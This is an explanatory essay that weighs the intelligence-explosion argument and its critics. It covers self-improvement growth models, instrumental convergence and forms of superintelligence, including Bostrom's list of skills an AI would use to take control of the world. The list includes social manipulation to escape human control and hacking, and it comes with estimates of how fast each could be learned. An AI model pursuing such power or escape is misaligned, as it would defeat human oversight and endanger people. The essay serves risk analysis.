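# Is Intelligence Enough to Make AI Dangerous? The Intelligence-Explosion Argument and Its Critics

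## What the dispute is about

According to the intelligence-explosion argument, AI systems able to do AI research could improve themselves until they far exceed human ability, and their intelligence would then make them dangerous. The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in 1965. Critics answer that intelligence alone is not dangerous. Some regard AI systems as tools without aims. Others think such systems lack qualities a dangerous actor needs, or that power comes from something other than intelligence.

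The dispute had few practical consequences for decades, until 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it, is called recursive self-improvement. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using its newest and most capable models to improve later ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The essay behind the announcement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes writing such speed limits into law. Also on 30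 November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, becomes relative to people. Companies can be wrong about their own products, and these statements don't settle whether the argument is sound.

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are built on a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and produce computer code. An agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself. Today it is usually a language model with access to other software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems.

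As of December 2026, AI systems have done things that no person had managed, but they still fall short at some ordinary office work. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the proof has thrown the mathematical world into disarray. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of the research group Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard the group expects of people. The two best models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities, met the employee standard.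 Hong and colleagues think part of the explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their systems to the test.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People who disagree about whether intelligence is dangerous may be using the word differently. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and drew from them a single sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". ("Agent" here is broader than in the AI industry's usage and covers anything that acts, people and animals included.)

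They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how good its situation is. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins lean heavily towards heads, an intelligent player works this out after some rounds and switches to two. The full measure adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

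Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

The formula does not take into account how the agent gets its results. Legg and Hutter regard reasoning, planning and learning as causes of intelligence. In its other common meaning, the word refers to these abilities themselves. A statement signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. General intelligence in this sense is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different fields. Someone can have a lot of it and still achieve very little because of poverty, bad luck or lack of interest.

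Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made this meaning more precise by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet leaves skill itself out of the definition because developers can produce it in a system that has no general capacity to learn. A person who plays chess well must have used such a capacity, since nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program may play even better because its makers gave it the relevant knowledge or unlimited practice, yet be unable to learn anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while Chollet's may be so narrow that its benchmark measures a knack for one class of puzzle.

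Whether intelligence is enough to make AI dangerous depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then a superintelligent AI can achieve its goals even where people object, own the computers and can reach the off switch. An AI that they could easily stop would be less intelligent by this definition. Power is the ability to bring about large effects in the world, including against opposition, so an AI that is superintelligent in this sense already has most of it. It would then need only a goal that conflicts with human interests to be dangerous. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), points out that by the same reasoning Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

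If intelligence is defined as success in achieving goals, totalled over all environments, then "intelligence is dangerous" is nearly true by definition. The exceptions are that the goal might be harmless, and that a high total does not guarantee success in the environment people live in. But this definition does not settle whether a machine that is extremely good at mathematics, programming and learning could do harm. Whether intelligence is dangerous is an open question only if intelligence means reasoning and learning.

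The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, similarly argue that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). In the first premise, they argue, superintelligence means something like human intelligence but more of it, and human intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and give up a monstrous one. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, their term for skill at finding means to a given end. They think the argument still fails if it uses this narrower sense throughout, because programs that play Go at a superhuman level already have such skill and never act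 outside the game.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It could compare the two only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has, and its ability to reflect would offer no protection. This seems right for a machine with one fixed goal that governs everything it does, but whether real AI systems have goals of that kind depends on how developers build them, not on the definition of intelligence. The argument also needs an account of how skill in one setting, such as the Go program's, becomes skill in the world at large, and Häggström's reply does not provide one.

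### The argument as a chain

With general intelligence understood as reasoning and learning, the case for danger needs four claims:

1. AI can improve AI, and goes on doing so until it far exceeds people.
2. General intelligence, combined with a machine's speed, memory and capacity for being copied, yields the other abilities that matter, such as persuasion and strategy.
3. Those abilities give power.
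4. The AI systems, or the people directing them, use that power harmfully.

The improvement claim rests on the fact that AI research is intellectual work, so a system that is good enough at it can help produce its own successor. If this process compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The claim is only about how capable the systems become, not what they would do.

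The claim about other abilities is meant to close the gap that the Go program exposes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, argues that persuading people is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and that a sufficiently capable mind could learn it. The FAQ bases its claim about power on a comparison with animals, noting that humans keep lions in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster.

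The claim about harm needs very different support depending on whether people direct the system or it acts for itself. If people direct it, it is enough that someone with access wants to do harm and that the system obeys. If the system acts for itself, much more has to be true. The usual argument starts from the thesis that an agent with almost any aim has some reason to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as money, computing power or continued operation, because they would help it achieve that aim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies two further premises that the argument needs to reach catastrophe. The first is that it is hard to give an AI agent the intended values, or at least hard to be confident of success before putting it to use. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would be a catastrophic danger to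 humanity. An agent could have some reason to want more resources without being disposed to disempower humanity to get them, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis about instrumental goals do not establish a version strong enough for the argument.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* divides the argument differently. It starts from the assumption that superhuman systems already exist, so it doesn't need the improvement claim. In its version, such systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be very bad by human standards, and the systems could take control of the future. It also points out that any version of the argument must show that the forces pushing AI systems towards pursuing goals are strong enough to lead to disaster, not merely that these forces exist. The same applies to self-improvement,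 which could be real but taper off, and to power, which could grow with ability but only slowly.

The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. A person can therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. But this calculation covers only one route to harm. Even if the improvement claim is false, systems that merely equal good human experts might be dangerous if there were enough of them.

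### What "intelligence alone is not dangerous" can mean

The objection has three readings, and each breaks the chain at a different place.

If AI has no aims, an AI system is a tool that produces effects only when and as a person uses it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the critic thezvi attributes to OpenAI the belief that AI can remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. This view counters the claim about harm only where that claim concerns systems acting for themselves. People could still use AI to cause harm, and a more capable tool makes a malicious user more dangerous. The view also depends on defining intelligence as reasoning and learning. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but they set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That objection does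 not apply to a tool, because its user supplies the objective.

On the missing-qualities reading, the other abilities do not come with general intelligence. A system might reason superbly and still lack social skill, practical judgement or creativity. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human abilities are separate in this way. Charles Spearman saw one general factor behind performance on all mental tasks, whereas Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences, including the ability to deal with other people. If machines follow Gardner's pattern, a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be bad at persuading a bank clerk. However, developers may be able to train the missing abilities separately, in which case the systems would be dangerous even though intelligence alone was not.

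On the no-power reading, which is Patel's, an AI could have all these abilities, including persuasion and strategy, and still not be powerful, so the step from ability to power fails. If power depends mainly on money, office, legal authority or the trust of large numbers of people, then a brilliant newcomer has to obtain these from their current holders, who can refuse.

None of the three readings bears on the improvement claim. Someone can consistently expect an intelligence explosion within a few years and think that the resulting systems will be harmless instruments, or brilliant employees with no authority. One can also doubt, without contradiction, that self-improvement will get far and still worry about what people will do with existing systems. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument altogether but still expect that badly designed or badly used AI could cause very significant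 damage.

The step of the argument that a person rejects also affects which precautions they find sensible. Someone who thinks that AI has no aims will worry mostly about who gets to use it. Someone who thinks that power comes from authority will focus on how much authority people hand over to machines. Limiting how fast AI can improve itself makes most sense to people who accept every step, or who are unsure which steps are right.

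## The argument that AI could improve itself into superintelligence

The claim that AI can improve AI until it far exceeds people goes back to a few lines I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

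The intelligence explosion comes from repeating one step, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to the successor and to each later machine.

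If this is right, each machine could be better than the last, but the argument doesn't establish how much better. If the gains shrink quickly enough, intelligence can keep rising forever without getting far above its starting point. Much of the later debate is about the size of the gains.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers wrote the argument out in premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. In this version, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", Chalmers's term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each of the three premises holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless something gets in the way:

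1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something prevents it. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within the next three decades.

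Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise about AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still have only ordinary intelligence. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's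 leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise seems fairly likely to be true.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument. It rests on an assumption that Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this assumption, every machine could design a better one, as Good's argument requires, without producing an explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no generation ever gets more than about 21% above the start.

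Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person designs nothing important. This example is weak support because it shows only that a small advantage can produce a large gain once. The thesis requires the advantage to produce gains in every generation, including after the easier ideas have been used up. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

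"Absent defeaters" is a narrower exception than it sounds. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a ban on the research, a general decision not to pursue it, and an AI system's disinclination to build a successor. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the systems never had the ability. If Chalmers had counted everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, his conclusion would have been trivially true.

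Chalmers thinks the most likely reason an explosion would not happen is a lack of motivation or active prevention. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not block such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Amodei's proposed speed limits would delay self-improvement and, if strict enough, could prevent an explosion. The argument therefore covers only what would happen if people and machines went ahead with self-improvement.

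### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI system can use its thinking to get better algorithms or faster or more computers, each of which gives it more or better thinking to reinvest. The outcome depends on how much each round adds to or improves its thinking.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

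Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback process depends on both the return from each round and how long each round takes.

For AI, Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

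- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that works on itself gets less out of every round, and progress peters out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI systems join in and gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
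- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** People have never been able to use the profits of agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system can make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It should have taken far longer if each improvement in brains had been much harder to find than the last. Evolution is also a very inefficient designer, so researchers who are themselves becoming more intelligent ought to do better.

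The evolutionary record suggests that improving a mind did not get steeply harder over the range that evolution covered, which is better evidence against a fizzle than for an explosion. But this evidence comes from a few species and uses elapsed time as a stand-in for effort, and Yudkowsky concedes that the record is hard to quantify. We also do not know whether improving software beyond the human level is a similar problem to evolving a better ape brain.

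Yudkowsky also expects that a self-improving system will either stall unless it gets outside help or grow rapidly, and that slow, steady self-improvement will happen only under a narrow range of conditions. Whether that range is narrow depends on how the returns change as the system improves, which Yudkowsky left as an open problem.

### Three feedback loops

An AI system depends on its software, the design of the chips that run it and the number of chips available, though Good and Chalmers write as if machines simply design machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a separate feedback loop for each of these three factors.

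In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the programs around a model. The main delay is training a new model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months, although some improvements to an existing model take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of chip designers such as Nvidia and chip manufacturers such as TSMC. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a useful number of better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. A new factory takes years to build.

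Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate the training data they need. Chip researchers mostly work elsewhere and pass on much of their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, so data on their work is harder to get. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

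The feedback loops could produce three kinds of explosion. Improving software might be enough on its own. If it isn't, improving chip technology as well might be, and if that still isn't enough, adding chip production might be. Davidson and colleagues think the full combination is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that, unless raw materials run short. The full combination would also be the slowest to start.

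An objection to one loop therefore doesn't rule out the others. If better algorithms soon run out, progress could surge briefly, stall, and then accelerate again years later as factories multiply. That would give people much more time to respond. It would also spread control among more companies and countries, because a software explosion could happen inside one company, while all the loops together would need mines, factories and power stations.

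### The growth equation

Most of the recent mathematics is about the software loop, with the stock of chips held constant. It starts from an equation for research by human beings that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols represent drags on progress.

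The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because some of them pursue the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, each doubling of technology takes the same staff about 1.4 times as long as the previous one. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population.

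Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people and do all of it. The amount of research labour then depends on how much compute the AI systems have and how efficiently they use it. If C is the compute and A is the efficiency of the software:

L = C · A

Putting C · A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δ and C^λ are both constants, so they can go into a single constant k:

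dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent p measures the net effect of the feedback and the drags. Better software now provides more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and progress accelerates. With λ at 0.7, for instance, p is 1.2 if β is 0.5, but 0.8 if β is 0.9.

The equation also implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient, and the time they take depends on p as follows.

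| Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

When p is 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at that date without crossing it, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. When p is 1.0 or 0.8, growth continues for ever but there is no such date.

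The three cases look similar at first. The first three doublings take about 16 months if p is 1.2 and 21 months if p is 0.8. Someone with rough data could easily mistake one for the other in the first year or two, even though the long-run outcomes are very different.

### A second number with the same name

Ord uses r for the growth exponent. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use r for the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Their r has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from human work before AI takes over the research.

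Eth and Davidson explain it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

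If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The dividing line is where each doubling needs twice as many papers, because the doubled workforce exactly offsets the increase. In Eth and Davidson's terms, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case, 1.7 in the accelerating case, and 1 on the dividing line.

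The two numbers are closely related. Because of duplication, a doubling of research effort is worth only λ doublings of useful work, and each doubling of the software uses up β of those. So r = λ/β, and the growth exponent is:

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

If there is no duplicated work, λ is 1 and this simplifies to p = 2 − 1/r.

Both r and p pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether the loop accelerates, but the same value above 1 implies a different rate of acceleration for each. With no duplicated work, an r of 3 corresponds to a p of only about 1.67, and each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. If p itself were 3, each doubling would take 25% as long. Mistaking an estimate of r for the growth exponent p therefore leads people to expect a much faster explosion than the estimate implies.

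The loop can still be dangerous if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They consider this very roughly comparable to the recent yearly progress of the best AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, except that it would start from systems that can already do all AI research. This case also makes Yudkowsky's choice between getting stuck and breaking through look too stark, since a loop can still produce a great deal while it slows.

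Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1 at present, though whether it would stay there with a fixed stock of chips is disputed. It must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what software can do with a given chip. They also assume that each doubling of effort produces a steady number of doublings in software. Costs in industries from shipbuilding to solar panels have followed a similar pattern as cumulative production grew, but that is indirect evidence, and Eth and Davidson consider this assumption one of the likelier sources of error in their analysis.

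### Why the length of each cycle matters

AI systems improve in steps. Developers have to find an improvement, train a system that uses it and put that system to work before it can help produce the next improvement. The growth equation leaves out this delay. It treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in software immediately helped to produce the next. Ord calls the delay the generation time and argues that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

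An example from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, shows how an asymptote can arise. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of designing faster computers and themselves run on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

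2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years only because each cycle is half as long as the one before. If every cycle took two years, only two would fit, and two finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The total would still be finite if the improvements were larger, or if cycles got shorter but couldn't go below some minimum length.

Ord turns this into a theorem. When improvement comes in steps, there is a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

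- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

For there to be an asymptote, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every cycle multiplies ability by a huge factor. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total is finite. There is then an asymptote even if the gains shrink from cycle to cycle, provided they don't shrink too fast. So the length of the cycles matters more than the size of the gains, which is not what one would guess from the growth equation.

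Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes a system capable, and the improvements would soon run out unless the model changed too. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

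If no cycle in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast rather than infinitely fast. From then on, their speed still grows very quickly, but exponentially, multiplying by 16 every year.

In the original equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote, meaning that it becomes infinite in a finite time. Once generation time is included, faster-than-exponential growth is more likely to have no asymptote. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. The original equation would suggest an asymptote ahead, but if the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, there would never be one.

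Ord sketches how an explosion might go if each cycle improved the systems by a constant factor. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time to develop and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as the systems approach a limit, which could be the best possible intelligence or a much lower level set by the training data or the type of software.

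The correction matters less for the question of danger than it might seem, because hardly anyone expected infinite intelligence. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes an asymptote would occur. People who use these models mostly claim that the curve would fit well for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of ability, before something interrupted the growth. Even without acceleration, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year, which Ord regards as potentially dangerous.

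The correction matters more for anyone trying to predict an explosion. Whether the process has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither establish that an explosion is under way nor rule one out. Evidence that p is currently above 1 is still useful, but how far and how fast generation times can fall is at least as informative. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

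### More labour is not the same as more intelligence

In the growth equation, A is the efficiency of software. When A rises 1,024-fold, the same chips can do 1,024 times as much of the research that the AI systems could already do, even if none of the systems becomes more intelligent. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

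Ord nevertheless treats the labour model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on making their successors more intelligent. The best strategy would presumably combine more labour with greater intelligence. Eth and Davidson go a little further by counting any improvement as a doubling if it raises total cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would. This accounts for greater intelligence only by converting it into an equivalent amount of labour. The conversion fails for any problem that a more intelligent researcher could solve but no number of ordinary ones could.

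Researchers prefer efficiency partly because intelligence has no agreed scale. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as the logarithm of the first. In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their odds of winning, so the same progress by chess programs can look linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds. The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little without a stated scale.

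Ord shows that asymptotes are less sensitive to this choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But the rule fails when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose engineers measure how long an AI system works, on average, between mistakes on a set of tasks. That figure could go to infinity on a particular date just because the system had become 100% reliable at those tasks, even if it were still poor at everything else. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of system good at work whose results can't be clearly scored.

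Chalmers anticipated part of this problem with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability. If programming ability explodes, any other ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning, will explode too. An ability that doesn't rise with programming might still improve if expert programmers can build separate systems that have it. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion important, but calls the extent of the connection an open question. An explosion in programming ability could therefore leave wisdom, or skill at waging war or making peace, largely unchanged.

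## The argument that speed, memory and copying supply the missing qualities

According to the missing-qualities objection, an AI could reason extremely well and still lack much of what makes a person dangerous. A successful conqueror or fraudster usually has charm, cunning, creativity, a sense of timing and long experience with people. The people who run countries and large companies are rarely the best abstract reasoners.

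Yudkowsky replies that the other qualities come from the brain too. In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI, a research institute he co-founded, he complains that people talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". He thinks the word "intelligence" makes them think of book learning, such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. But people also use their brains to tell jokes and make friends, and they used them to invent guns and money. Yudkowsky describes creativity as the brain's power to find a path to something that seems impossible. If brains learn to be charming and creative, a machine that can learn whatever brains learn could too.

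*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, builds this reply into its definition of intelligence, which covers whatever separates humans from mice, including an orator's power to move a crowd. By that definition, an AI without charisma is less intelligent. This clarifies what the book warns about, but it doesn't show that developers who create a superb reasoner and learner will also get an orator.

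The remark about kidneys leaves a similar gap. Brains also regulate hunger and heartbeat, so showing that the brain does something doesn't show that reasoning and learning are enough to do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, gives an example that counts against the simplest version of the argument. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, though their minds are otherwise normal. Bostrom takes such cases to show that some human talents need specialised circuitry as well as general intelligence.

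Defenders of the argument must therefore explain how a system that starts with reasoning and learning could acquire the missing qualities. They point to advantages that software has over brains.

### Three ways to surpass people

Much of this account comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter on these forms, compares them to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that dogs cannot.

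Speed helps most when every step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Many copies help when a job can be divided into parts, as in checking a million lines of code. Some problems may need a new kind of idea that neither speed nor copying would produce.

Bostrom thinks these differences matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could do the research needed to create the others. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after developing new abilities. An AI that at first fits the popular picture of a brilliant but awkward nerd might be good enough at AI research to give itself better social skills. This assumes that skill at AI research is enough to produce social skill, and Chalmers considered it an open question how far such connections extend.

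Bostrom also lists six skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*. He calls a skill a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The last column below, which is not Bostrom's, gives rough times that bear on whether an AI could learn each skill quickly.

| Skill | What an AI could use it for | How soon a learner finds out whether an attempt worked |
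|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Minutes for a small software change, months for a new model |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Often years, sometimes never |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | Minutes for one request, years for a political movement |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, stealing money | Usually seconds to days |
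| Technology research | Building weapons or surveillance systems | Seconds in a simulation, months or years for some experiments |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence | Days to years |

### How software could learn what people learn

Speed could make up for a lack of quick wit. Electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, but a language model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce one word, so its advantage in thinking speed is much smaller. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times, a ten-second pause in a negotiation would give the AI the equivalent of more than eight minutes to reread the documents, consider what the other side wants and discard several bad replies. It could then work out step by step an answer that a person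 would need talent to find in ten seconds.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* also argues that an AI equal to Einstein but running 200 times as fast might make a revolutionary discovery about once a week instead of once every five years. That holds only for discoveries that require only thought. Astronomers tested general relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919, and a faster Einstein would still have had to wait for an eclipse.

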